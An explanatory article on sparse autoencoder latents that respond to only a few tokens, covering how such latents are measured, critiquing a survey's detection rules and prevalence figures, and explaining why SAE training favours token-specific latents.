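# Sparse autoencoder latents that respond to only a few tokens, and what they show about function

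## What a latent is, and four different claims about it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations to break each activation vector into a few simpler parts. These parts come from a large dictionary of units called latents, nearly all of which are zero on any given piece of text. Some latents respond to a theme across many wordings, while others respond to one word or punctuation mark. People can easily take a latent of the second kind for a component with a dedicated job inside the model.

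### The apostrophe latent

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) described an early example, latent 556 in one of their dictionaries. They worked mainly with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. They counted the tokens (the words, word fragments and punctuation marks into which a model splits text) on which the latent was active. Most were apostrophes, especially where the latent was strongly active. Where it was weakly active, other punctuation marks also appeared, so their remark that the latent activates only for apostrophes is slightly stronger than their histogram supports.

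Removing the latent's contribution lowered the model's prediction for the next token "s" more than for any other. This token follows an apostrophe in possessives and in contractions such as "let's".

In the same work, a different latent responds to the apostrophe in "I'll", "we'll" and "they'll", and another to the apostrophe in "don't" and "won't", so latent 556 is not active on every apostrophe. Latent 556 was also found deliberately, by ranking latents by their response to an apostrophe in a test sentence. A latent for apostrophes after the letter O, as in "O'Brien", ranked above it. The example shows that an SAE can contain such latents, but not how common they are.

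### How a transformer builds the vector

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, first splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a running sum. Each text position has a vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. Attention layers move information from one position to another, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers between them work on each position separately. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

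After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into one raw score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A final step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

When an apostrophe is its own token, it has the same embedding in "I'll" as in "don't". A latent that responds to the apostrophe in only one of them must depend on information that attention has brought in from earlier positions. So a latent can respond to only a few tokens and still be sensitive to context.

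However, knowing only the current token is enough to predict something about the next one. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. At best, such a model can approximate bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. Larger models have the same direct path, and it seems to help with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". A direction that encoded only "this token is an apostrophe" could raise the logit of "s" in the same way.

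### What the autoencoder computes

Let $x$ be the activation vector at one position, with $n$ entries. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, an SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder produces $M$ non-negative numbers, one activation $f_i(x)$ for each latent, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the original vector. Each latent $i$ has a decoder vector $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of $f_i(x)\,d_i$ over all latents plus a constant. $M$ is normally much larger than $n$. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, analysed SAEs with 24,576 latents per layer for GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions.

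With so many directions available, the SAE could rebuild a vector in countless ways. Training usually narrows the choice by minimising

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and $S$ penalises the use of many latents at once. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Cunningham and colleagues used the sum of the activations (the L1 norm) for $S$, and made the encoder and decoder share one matrix.

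The function $\sigma$ decides which latents count as active, and three versions are in common use:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone; its usual partner is the L1 penalty, which has the side effect of shrinking the activations that survive.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values at each position and sets the rest to zero, which, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out, removes the need for a sparsity penalty.
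- JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold $\theta$ to zero and passes larger values through unchanged; Rajamanoharan and colleagues train it with a penalty on the number of active latents (the L0 norm).

This choice affects how narrow a latent looks. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a toy case in which the encoder's value for a property is low, but sometimes positive, when the property is absent. A ReLU keeps those positive values as weak false activations, while a threshold removes them. Latent 556 came from a ReLU SAE, so some of the activations on stray punctuation at the bottom of its histogram may be false in this way. They may equally reflect a real similarity between apostrophes and other punctuation, which is how Cunningham and colleagues interpret them.

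An SAE is also only an approximation of the model it describes. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose from 25 to 40. It therefore helps to distinguish latents from features, although much of the literature calls both "features". A latent is a unit of the SAE, while a feature is a property that the language model represents. A given latent may capture a feature well, partly or not at all.

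### Ways of examining a latent

The logit lens takes the least compute of these methods and needs no text. It treats an intermediate vector as though it were the final one, multiplying $d_i$ by the unembedding to see which tokens receive high scores. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to a last-layer latent that is active on tokens inside parentheses, and the top tokens were all variants of the closing parenthesis. Many different tokens activate this latent, but it promotes only a narrow set, so the range of tokens that activate a latent is a poor guide to the range it promotes. The logit lens is less dependable in early layers because later layers still transform what the latent adds.

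In zero-ablation, the researcher replaces $x$ with $x - f_i(x)\,d_i$ in the running model, lets the remaining layers run and measures what changes. For latent 556, Cunningham and colleagues used a milder variant, lowering $x$ along the latent's direction only until the latent became inactive.

Steering instead adds a multiple of $d_i$ to the vector. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a well-known case in which turning up the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet's replies centre on the bridge. Steering shows what a direction can do when someone forces it on, but not whether the model relies on that direction at the strengths that occur in ordinary text.

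Finally, there are too many latents, often tens of thousands, for people to interpret by hand, so researchers have language models write descriptions of them. In the protocol of Cunningham and colleagues, GPT-4 was given five of the text fragments that most strongly activated a latent and proposed an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activations on ten other fragments, half of them highly activating and half random. The latent's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Among the first five latents in one layer, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. GPT-4 was given no information about the latent's effect on the model's output, so a high score shows only that the description predicts when the latent fires.

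### Four claims

A reader who has seen the histogram for latent 556 might conclude any of the following:

1. The latent fires on few distinct tokens.
2. It detects those tokens.
3. It tracks a meaning, such as possession.
4. The model uses it for a specialised function, such as supplying the "s" of a possessive.

For a latent that already looks narrow, each claim is stronger than the one above it and needs a different kind of evidence.

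We can check whether a latent fires on only a few tokens by running the model over a large and varied body of text and counting every token on which the latent is active, even weakly. Looking only at the strongest examples is not enough. For instance, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the bridge latent from *Golden Gate Claude* is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge, and that naming it after its top examples gives a false sense of security.

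The histogram measures the latent's precision, which is the share of its activations that fall on apostrophes. A detector should also have high recall, which means it fires on most of the apostrophes in the text. Latent 556 misses some apostrophes, so it falls short as a detector of them. It might do well under a narrower description, but that would require a new count. The description would also have to refer to what comes before the apostrophe, because a model that reads from left to right has not yet processed the "s".

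To show that a latent tracks a meaning rather than a word, one has to test it on different words with the same meaning and on the same word with different meanings. Anthropic reported that the bridge latent fires on images of the bridge and on discussions of it in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek and other languages. No short list of English tokens could account for that, although the objection about weak activations still applies. For latent 556, the corresponding test would use phrases like "the house of Dave", which express possession without an apostrophe. The evidence so far suggests that this latent tracks spelling, because Cunningham and colleagues connect it both with possessives and with "let's", where the apostrophe does not mark possession.

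A latent has a specialised function if removing its direction impairs one particular job in the model's computation and has little effect on other jobs. The drop in "s" is good evidence that the direction matters to the expected prediction, but there is much less evidence that other jobs are unaffected. Removing latent 556 lowered about 12,000 logits to some degree, and the figure shows only the drops larger than 0.1 to stay readable. Many of the small drops may be harmless, but the case study doesn't measure how well the model did at anything else, or whether removing another latent of similar strength would have lowered "s" as much. The answer can also depend on the SAE, since Cho and colleagues found that how replaceable single-token latents are varies with the SAE training recipe, even on the same model.

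Narrow activation shows only that the latent fires on few tokens. In the formulas above, the activation $f_i(x)$ is the output of the encoder, which is not part of the language model, so no layer of the model receives that number in normal operation. Two latents could have identical activation histograms even if later layers use one decoder vector heavily and are unaffected by the other. Only an intervention on the model would reveal this difference.

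### The grandmother cell

Cho and colleagues call single-token latents the SAE analogue of grandmother cells, hypothetical neurons that each encode one specific and complex thing, such as a person's grandmother. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, recounts that the term began as a joke in a 1969 lecture by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, about a surgeon who cuts out the brain cells that encode a patient's mother, removing all his associations with her. The comparison is tempting because the cells in the story are selective and cutting them out works, so a reader who finds a latent that fires on one word readily assumes that removing it would remove the model's associations with that word.

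Neurons in the human medial temporal lobe respond on average to only 1–3% of the pictures that patients see, according to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*. But the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, as *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes. Barwich argues that selective firing cannot show that a single cell does the encoding, because a small group of cells with overlapping responses would also produce it.

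## Measuring how few tokens a latent responds to

Counting the tokens a latent fires on can show whether it responds to only a few, but the same latent can look narrow by one measure and broad by another. Some measures require every activation in a large sample of text, while others require only the latent's strongest activations, which public databases already list. The largest survey of single-token latents relies mainly on those lists.

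### Spread over tokens

The simplest measure is $N$, the number of distinct tokens on which a latent activates at least once in a sample of text. $N$ counts a token with one stray activation the same as a token with ten thousand strong ones. It also tends to grow with the sample, so values of $N$ are comparable only between samples of similar size.

Token entropy reduces the weight of stray activations by using each token's share of the total, $p_t = A_t / \sum_s A_s$:

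$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

If all the activation falls on one token, $H$ is zero. The effective number of tokens, $2^H$, is the number of equally active tokens that would have the same entropy. A latent that puts 90% of its activation on one token and 10% on another has an entropy of 0.47 bits and an effective number of about 1.4, although $N$ is 2. A latent that divides its activation evenly over five tokens has an entropy of 2.32 bits and an effective number of exactly 5.

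Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used token entropy to compare trained models with randomised ones. They calculated it only on each latent's maximally activating examples, so their values don't cover weak activations.

Because $A_t$ is a total, entropy also depends on how common each token is. If a latent fires equally strongly on "the" and on "sovereign", nearly all of the total will come from "the", and the latent will seem to respond only to that word. Entropy also doesn't measure whether tokens are spellings of the same word, so a latent for five forms of "park" can have the same entropy, 2.32 bits, as a latent for five unrelated words.

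Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, report the share of a latent's activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens, a set written here as $T_{30}$:

$$C_{30} = \sum_{t \in T_{30}} p_t$$

A share near 1 means that the latent is fairly narrow, but it doesn't distinguish a latent for one token from a latent for thirty. The share also depends on how the 30 tokens are chosen. Ma and colleagues rank tokens by mean activation per occurrence, so a common token with a modest mean can account for much of the total activation and still be left off the list. They also exclude tokens that occur fewer than five times. Each sample has at most 64,000 tokens (1,000 texts of up to 64 tokens each), so a latent for an uncommon word could get a low share because the word occurred too few times to be listed.

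Normalised entropy is entropy divided by its largest possible value. If that value is $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of distinct tokens the latent responds to, an even split over two tokens and an even split over 2,000 both score 1. Normalised entropy measures how even the spread is, so a reader also needs to know $N$ to tell whether the latent responds to only a few tokens.

### Precision and recall

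All of these measures start from the places where the latent fires, so none of them can reveal low recall. Let $F$ be the set of positions where the latent fires and $W$ the set of positions where the word occurs:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap W|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap W|}{|W|}$$

Suppose a latent fires 100 times in a sample, 95 of them on a word that occurs 1,000 times. Its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.095. A histogram of its activations would show almost nothing but that word, and its token entropy would be low. Yet the latent did not fire on the other 905 occurrences of the word, so its firing depends on something besides the word. That might be the preceding words, the word's sense, or another latent that fires instead in some contexts.

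Precision and recall treat a barely positive activation like a very strong one unless the researcher sets a threshold. They also depend on the description being tested. The latent in the example might have high recall for a narrower description, such as the word at the start of a sentence, but someone has to propose that description before it can be scored.

Other researchers measure narrowness by concept instead of by token, using text that people or programs have labelled. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, score how much a unit's distribution of activations differs between concepts. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, propose a score for how well a single latent isolates a concept such as toxicity. A latent can score well on these measures while firing on hundreds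 of different tokens. A unit with a single meaning is usually called *monosemantic*, and *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that some common criteria for this give only inconclusive evidence. According to the paper, the unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, which counting tokens cannot establish.

### How Cho and colleagues find single-token latents

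Cho and colleagues surveyed 3.9 million latents from SAEs for six models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Their data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAEs and lists the text that most strongly activates each latent. They took the top 20 entries for each latent and applied three rules.

The first rule uses the gap ratio. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the highest and second-highest activations in the list,

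$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1},$$

and a latent passes if its gap is at least 0.3. The next rule uses lexical purity, the share of the 20 entries that belong to the most frequent word, which must be at least 0.6. Capital letters and leading spaces make no difference to purity, and in practice Cho and colleagues also group inflected forms that share a stem. Finally, the top token must be a complete word, which they recognise by the space that the tokenizer attaches to its front.

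Because tokens are grouped by stem, "single-token" covers a whole family of vocabulary entries. For example, a latent labelled "commenting" also has "commented", "comment" and "comments" among its top entries. Another, labelled "Parks", has "parks", "Park", "parking" and "Recreation". The stem "park" includes both green spaces and parking for cars, so high purity doesn't guarantee a single meaning.

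The number of latents that qualify depends heavily on the cut-offs. These are the counts for GPT-2 Small, whose SAEs have 294,912 latents over 12 layers:

| Gap cut-off | Purity cut-off | Complete word required | Latents found | Share of all latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | No | 12,847 | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 0.12% |
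| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.05% |

Cho and colleagues use the fourth row as their standard. The count falls from 7,171 to 148, a factor of 48. The largest single drop comes from the complete-word rule, which removes more than nine in ten latents at nearly the same gap and purity. This rule doesn't measure how few tokens a latent responds to. The apostrophe latent that Cunningham and colleagues described would fail it, because the apostrophe in "don't" has no space before it. A latent for a common word ending would also fail, however selective it was.

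Cho and colleagues report a prevalence of 1.48% for GPT-2 Small, which they calculate by dividing the 364 qualifying latents from all 12 layers by 24,576, the number of latents in one layer. If every latent in the model qualified, this method would give a prevalence of 1,200%. Dividing by all 294,912 latents gives about 0.12%. The choice of denominator also affects comparisons between models, since a model with 42 layers has more layers contributing to the count than one with 12.

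### Problems with the gap ratio

Cho and colleagues call their standard cut-offs conservative and compare the gap with a chance model, in which a random process divides activation among 20 tokens. The 99th percentile of the gap in this model is 0.77. But their cut-off is only 0.3, and in the simplest version of such a model, where every way of dividing the activation is equally likely, about 35% of random latents would meet it. High purity is much less likely to arise by chance, and the purity cut-off is mainly what excludes random patterns.

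The gap ratio is meant to measure how far the top token dominates the others, but its formula doesn't require $v_1$ and $v_2$ to come from different words. Cho and colleagues list a latent for "follow" with a purity of 1.00 and a gap of 0.40. Since purity is 1.00, every entry in its list is a form of "follow", including the two that set the gap. The gap of 0.40 therefore compares two occurrences of "follow" and doesn't measure how strongly the latent responds to other words.

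The survey would therefore reject a latent that fires at exactly the same strength on every occurrence of one word and never on anything else. Such a latent would have precision, recall and purity of 1 and a token entropy of zero, but its gap would also be zero. Using the gap between the strongest activation on the main word and the strongest on any other word would avoid the problem.

Purity calculated over 20 entries must be a multiple of 0.05, but seven of the eight example latents have other values, such as 0.64 and 0.81. Either some lists had fewer than 20 usable entries or the calculation differed from the published formula, so anyone who repeats the survey using only the formula may get different counts.

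There is still good evidence that the detector finds latents connected with particular words. For 64% of the latents at the standard cut-offs, the automated explanation on Neuronpedia contains the top token, compared with 8% for the rest. Cho and colleagues treat this evidence as independent of activations, but the explanations come from activating examples, so some agreement is inevitable. The decoder vectors provide more independent evidence because the three rules don't use them. In the logit lens, 89% of the single-token latents promote their own top token most strongly, compared with 12% of the others.

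### What the strongest examples leave out

A list of 20 entries covers a very small share of most latents' activations. Neuronpedia's examples for the GPT-2 Small SAEs come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. Cho and colleagues give the "follow" latent a sparsity of 0.021%. If that is the share of tokens on which it fires, it would fire about 660 times in a sample of this size, and the 20 strongest activations would be 3% of the total. The other 97% could fall on "follow", on words with a related meaning or on unrelated text without changing the latent's purity.

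These measures can give very different results for the same latent. Suppose that a latent fires 200 times on "follow" with a strength of about 5, and 400 times on assorted other words with a strength of about 0.5. Its top 20 entries are all "follow", so its purity is 1. But "follow" accounts for 83% of the latent's total activation and only a third of the times it fires. A reader who saw only the purity would greatly overestimate how selective the latent is.

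To see the rest, a researcher can divide the latent's activations into bands, from just above zero to the maximum, then count the activations in each band and read a random sample of them. The count matters because the weakest band often holds the most activations. If the top bands contain only the word and the lower ones contain a mixture, the word is a fair description of the strong activations but not of the latent as a whole. As with the apostrophe latent, the weak activations may be noise or a sign of a broader property.

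Short lists also make the measures unstable. The gap depends on two activations out of a sample of millions of tokens, so a different sample can change it a lot. Cho and colleagues tested shorter lists for GPT-2 Small using a fresh export of the Neuronpedia data. At the standard cut-offs, they found 219 single-token latents with 5 entries per latent, 171 with 7 and 164 with 10. They had found 364 in the original export, which had 20 entries per latent. Within the fresh export, longer lists gave lower counts, so list length alone is unlikely to explain the original export's higher count. They warn that the two exports are not on a common scale.

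They also report a mean entropy of 2.23 for single-token latents and 2.28 for the others, as a sign that single-token latents are more concentrated. These values are hard to reconcile with token entropy. They look like entropies in nats over the ten strongest entries, with repeated entries for the same word counted separately, for which the maximum is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. If so, both groups are close to an even spread over the ten entries. A latent that fired ten times on one token with equal strength would get the maximum value by this method, although its token entropy would be zero.

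### Prevalence by layer

In GPT-2 Small, 331 of the 364 single-token latents (91%) are in the SAE for layer 0. Layer 1 has 17, and no later layer has more than 4. According to Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 0-res-jb* page, the layer 0 SAE reads the residual stream before the first transformer block. Attention has not yet acted at that point, so none of this SAE's latents can respond to context. Yet only 1.35% of them pass the three rules, so a latent can depend only on the current token and still respond to many tokens.

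Other SAE families use the label "layer 0" differently. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) is a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, and its residual-stream SAEs read the vector after each block. Their layer 0 already includes one round of attention and one MLP, so the set has no equivalent of GPT-2's layer 0.

Broader measures also suggest that early layers are the most tied to individual tokens. Heap and colleagues found that token entropy rises with depth in trained Pythia models. Ma and colleagues measured latents in every layer of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct and found that concentration on the top 30 tokens was lower in the middle layers than in early or late layers. The results differ for late layers, but the studies used different models and measures, and only Heap and colleagues limited their analysis to the strongest examples.

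Cho and colleagues report that single-token latents are spread much more evenly across layers in the Gemma models. In Gemma-2-2B, no layer holds more than 6% of them. These counts come from a second detector, developed for their ablation experiments, which compares each latent's decoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary rather than using activations. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated directions. A latent qualifies if its best match has a cosine above 0.2 and stands out from its second-best match more than is the case for 99% of the latents in that layer.

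Since the second detector takes its candidates from the top 1% of each layer, it can never select more than about 1% of a layer's latents, and it will tend to spread its selections across the layers. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B it selected 328 of 32,768 latents, which is the entire 1%. Cho and colleagues also applied it to eight SAEs of equal width for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It selected between 0.92% and 0.99% of the latents in six of them, and about 0.4% in the other two. Six results so close to the 1% limit can't show much about differences between those SAEs, which weakens the paper's conclusion that the activation function makes little difference in middle layers.

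### Prevalence by model size and SAE family

With the activation rules, prevalence falls as models grow, from 1.48% in GPT-2 Small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. The Gemma SAEs belong to a family called Gemma Scope. For Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs from Llama Scope, Cho and colleagues report a prevalence 46 times lower than for Gemma-2-9B. Working backwards from these percentages and the width of one layer gives the approximate number of latents behind them:

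| Model | Latents in all layers | Found by activation rules | Found by decoder vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 294,912 | 364 (0.12%) | One layer only |
| Gemma-2-2B | 425,984 | about 77 (0.02%) | 2,626 (0.62%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 688,128 | about 23 (0.003%) | 3,759 (0.55%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,048,576 | about 1 (0.0001%) | 2,872 (0.27%) |

The two Gemma models make the cleaner comparison because they share a tokenizer and an SAE family. The fall between them is large by the activation rules and small by the decoder vectors. Cho and colleagues also describe a steeper fall at layer 0, from 1.35% in GPT-2 Small to 0.50% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.01% in Gemma-2-9B, but this series seems to mix the two detectors. The 0.50% matches the 82 latents that the decoder method found in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, whereas the activation rules found only about 77 in the whole model. The decoder method found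 76 latents, or 0.46%, in layer 0 of Gemma-2-9B, so there is almost no fall between the Gemma models when that method is used for both.

Prevalence also depends on SAE width. In GPT-2 Small, Cho and colleagues found that it rose from 0.8% to 1.48% as the SAE grew from 4 to 32 times the width of the model's residual stream. The Llama Scope SAEs in the survey have twice as many latents per layer as the Gemma Scope ones, so on this evidence their greater width should have raised their prevalence.

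The 46-fold difference between families depends on very few latents. A count of 23 latents in a width of 16,384 and one in a width of 32,768 would produce it, and one more in Llama Scope would halve it. Dividing by all latents instead of one layer's width changes the ratio to about 35, and with the decoder method the difference is only twofold. The survey's text also gives 0.17 as the upper end of the gap ratios in Llama Scope. If that is the true maximum, no latent there could pass the cut-off of 0.3, and the ratio between families would be undefined.

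Reports differ on which layers the 46-fold difference covers. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an earlier workshop paper by the same group on 3.5 million latents from five models, gives it for layer 0. In July 2026, Cho and colleagues gave it for all layers together. Their later figures are consistent only with the all-layer version. A prevalence of 0.01% at layer 0 of Gemma-2-9B means one or two latents, so if Llama Scope had even one such latent there, the ratio could not exceed 4.

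Cho and colleagues suspect that converting the SAEs from TopK to JumpReLU distorted the Llama Scope count. Llama Scope (He et al.) made this conversion after training, with the threshold set to keep the average number of active latents the same. The conversion changes which weak activations are set to zero, but apart from rescaling each latent, it leaves values above the threshold as they were. The rescaling multiplies $v_1$ and $v_2$ by the same factor, so it doesn't change the gap. The conversion alone therefore seems unlikely to have pushed nearly every gap below 0.3.

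The gap ratio may be part of the explanation, since a latent that responds to its word with steady strength has a small gap. The decoder method selected 2,872 latents in Llama Scope, and all of them fired on their expected token at least once in 4,096 sequences of text. This is a very weak test of recall and doesn't measure precision, but the result makes it unlikely that Llama Scope has almost no latents tied to single words.

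## Why SAE training produces token-specific latents

Latents tied to single words only partly reflect how a language model works. They arise partly because the model's activations contain information about the current token, and partly because such latents lower the loss that SAE training minimises. Common tokens dominate the training data, and wide dictionaries have room for narrow latents. The sparsity penalty is also lower when one latent represents several of a word's properties together, and it preserves stable signals better than varied ones.

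### Common tokens dominate the training data

Every residual-stream vector starts as a token's embedding. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) measured how much of the current token remains in later layers. They compared the vectors at the ends of about 38,000 prompts with the vectors the model produces for each vocabulary token preceded only by a start-of-sequence marker. In every model and layer they tested, more than 20% of the time the closest match was the prompt's last token or a near-identical one, such as the same word with a capital letter. This rate is far above chance, and it held even for Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

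The match improves with a little context, and in GPT-2 Small the last three tokens of a prompt were generally enough to approximate the vector that the whole prompt produces. Dooms and Wilhelm measured this with cosine similarity, which can be high even for unrelated positions because vectors in a transformer often share a large common component. This makes the ranking of tokens better evidence than the raw similarity.

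The training text adds a second effect because an SAE's loss is an average over positions. A token that fills 1% of positions therefore has 10,000 times the weight of one that fills one position in a million. Dooms and Wilhelm found that in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, some n-grams (short sequences of tokens) are millions of times more common than an arbitrary n-gram. The beginnings of texts make the imbalance worse, because the first vector in each text depends on only one token and the second on only two, and these short contexts recur often.

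If frequency matters in this way, SAEs should reconstruct common tokens best. Dooms and Wilhelm found that they do in layers 5, 8 and 11 of GPT-2 Small, using the same public SAEs that Cho and colleagues surveyed. Common tokens also activate fewer latents than rarer ones. A very common token tends to have its own latent, while rarer tokens tend to share one with others of similar meaning.

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of the latents in these SAEs reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs, with some latents in both groups. Dooms and Wilhelm also tested whether a latent's response to isolated tokens predicts where it fires in longer text. In layer 8, 76% of latents responded to at least one isolated token. Of these, the prediction matched the top token for 39% and at least one token for 66%, or about 30% and 50% of all latents in the layer.

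This test measures whether a latent depends on the current token, not how few tokens it responds to, so a latent for numbers in general would also pass. The 24% of latents that responded to no isolated token may depend on longer context. Some latents in layer 8 responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm describe their behaviour as more semantically interesting.

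They also described each of the first 21 latents in layer 8. Nine respond to a single token, such as "Pier", "recipe" or "told", and another four respond to a small set, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". The survey by Cho and colleagues, however, found no more than four single-token latents among all 24,576 in that layer. This difference is too large to be due to chance, but the survey's gap and complete-word rules can explain it, since they exclude latents with steady activations and latents for fragments such as "Ste". Single-token latents are common in the middle of GPT-2 Small by a looser and more intuitive standard.

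The choice of text used to examine a latent can also make it look narrower than it is. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) applied an SAE trained on OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages, to other kinds of text. One latent that fires on the occasional French loan word in English fires widely on French Wikipedia. Another, which responds to islands and beaches in the training data, fires inside nested indentation in computer code.

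### A lookup table for tokens

Since token identity takes up so many latents, Dooms and Wilhelm stored it separately. Their tokenized SAE has a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. If $t$ is the current token, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t).$$

The table gives a first approximation of the activation from the token alone, so the latents have to reconstruct only the remainder. Each entry starts as a scaled copy of the vector the model produces for that token without context, and training then adjusts it. The encoder is the same as in an ordinary SAE, so it still receives the full activation, including the token's contribution.

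In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. Tokenized SAEs also did better in a larger model, Pythia-1.4B. Replacing the activations at layer 12 with an ordinary SAE's reconstruction raised prediction loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for a tokenized SAE. At layer 20, the increases were 15.5% and 12.1%. Part of the gain may come from extra capacity, since the GPT-2 table adds about 50,000 vectors to an SAE with only 12,288 latents.

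To count token-specific latents, Dooms and Wilhelm ran every vocabulary token through the model in isolation and recorded which latents had an activation above 5. In the tokenized SAEs, fewer than 5% of latents responded to any single token. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 76% above, because the threshold was fixed and activation scales can differ between SAEs. But a second measure also suggests that tokenized SAEs have fewer token-specific latents. Their encoder vectors are much less similar to the vectors for isolated tokens than the encoder vectors of an ordinary SAE trained identically.

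They then scored latents by hand, without knowing which SAE each came from. They rated complexity from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning) and consistency from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (no exceptions). The ReLU and TopK SAEs were their own, and RES-JB is the public SAE described above.

| SAE for layer 8 | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| ReLU with table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
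| TopK | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK with table | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| RES-JB, no table | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The table raised complexity by 1.8 points for ReLU and 1.3 for TopK. However, the scores cover only 20 latents per SAE, and two SAEs without a table, ReLU and RES-JB, differ by 1.4 points. Training details may therefore matter about as much as the table. A mistake during training also left the ReLU version's table at its starting values, so the ReLU result shows the effect of a fixed table, not a learned one. Dooms and Wilhelm describe the scores as preliminary.

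### Wider dictionaries split latents

When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace a general one, which is known as feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for question marks, periods and commas. It also cites a finding that when the dictionary size doubles, only a third of the latents in the larger SAE represent new concepts. The rest represent much the same concepts as the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

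In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a split of this kind in an SAE for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". They detected such splits by training a classifier on the most informative latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted an additional latent as part of a split if it noticeably improved the classifier. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

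Splitting eventually produces latents for individual words. Dooms and Wilhelm examined SAEs of increasing width for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and counted how many isolated tokens strongly activated each latent. The smallest SAEs had too few latents to use any for single tokens or small sets of them. In medium-sized SAEs, latents responded to groups of tokens, and in the largest they responded to specific tokens.

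The L1 penalty explains why splitting lowers the loss. Suppose an SAE rebuilds a vector from two latents, with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ and decoder vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length 1. The L1 cost is $a_1 + a_2$. A single latent pointing straight at the same vector would need an activation equal to the vector's length, and by the triangle inequality

$$\lVert a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 \rVert_2 \le a_1 + a_2,$$

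with equality only if $d_1$ and $d_2$ point the same way. One dedicated latent is therefore always at least as cheap as two shared ones. Dorrell shows that with unlimited latents, one optimal solution gives every data point a latent of its own. Fewer are enough if several points lie on the same ray from the SAE's constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$.

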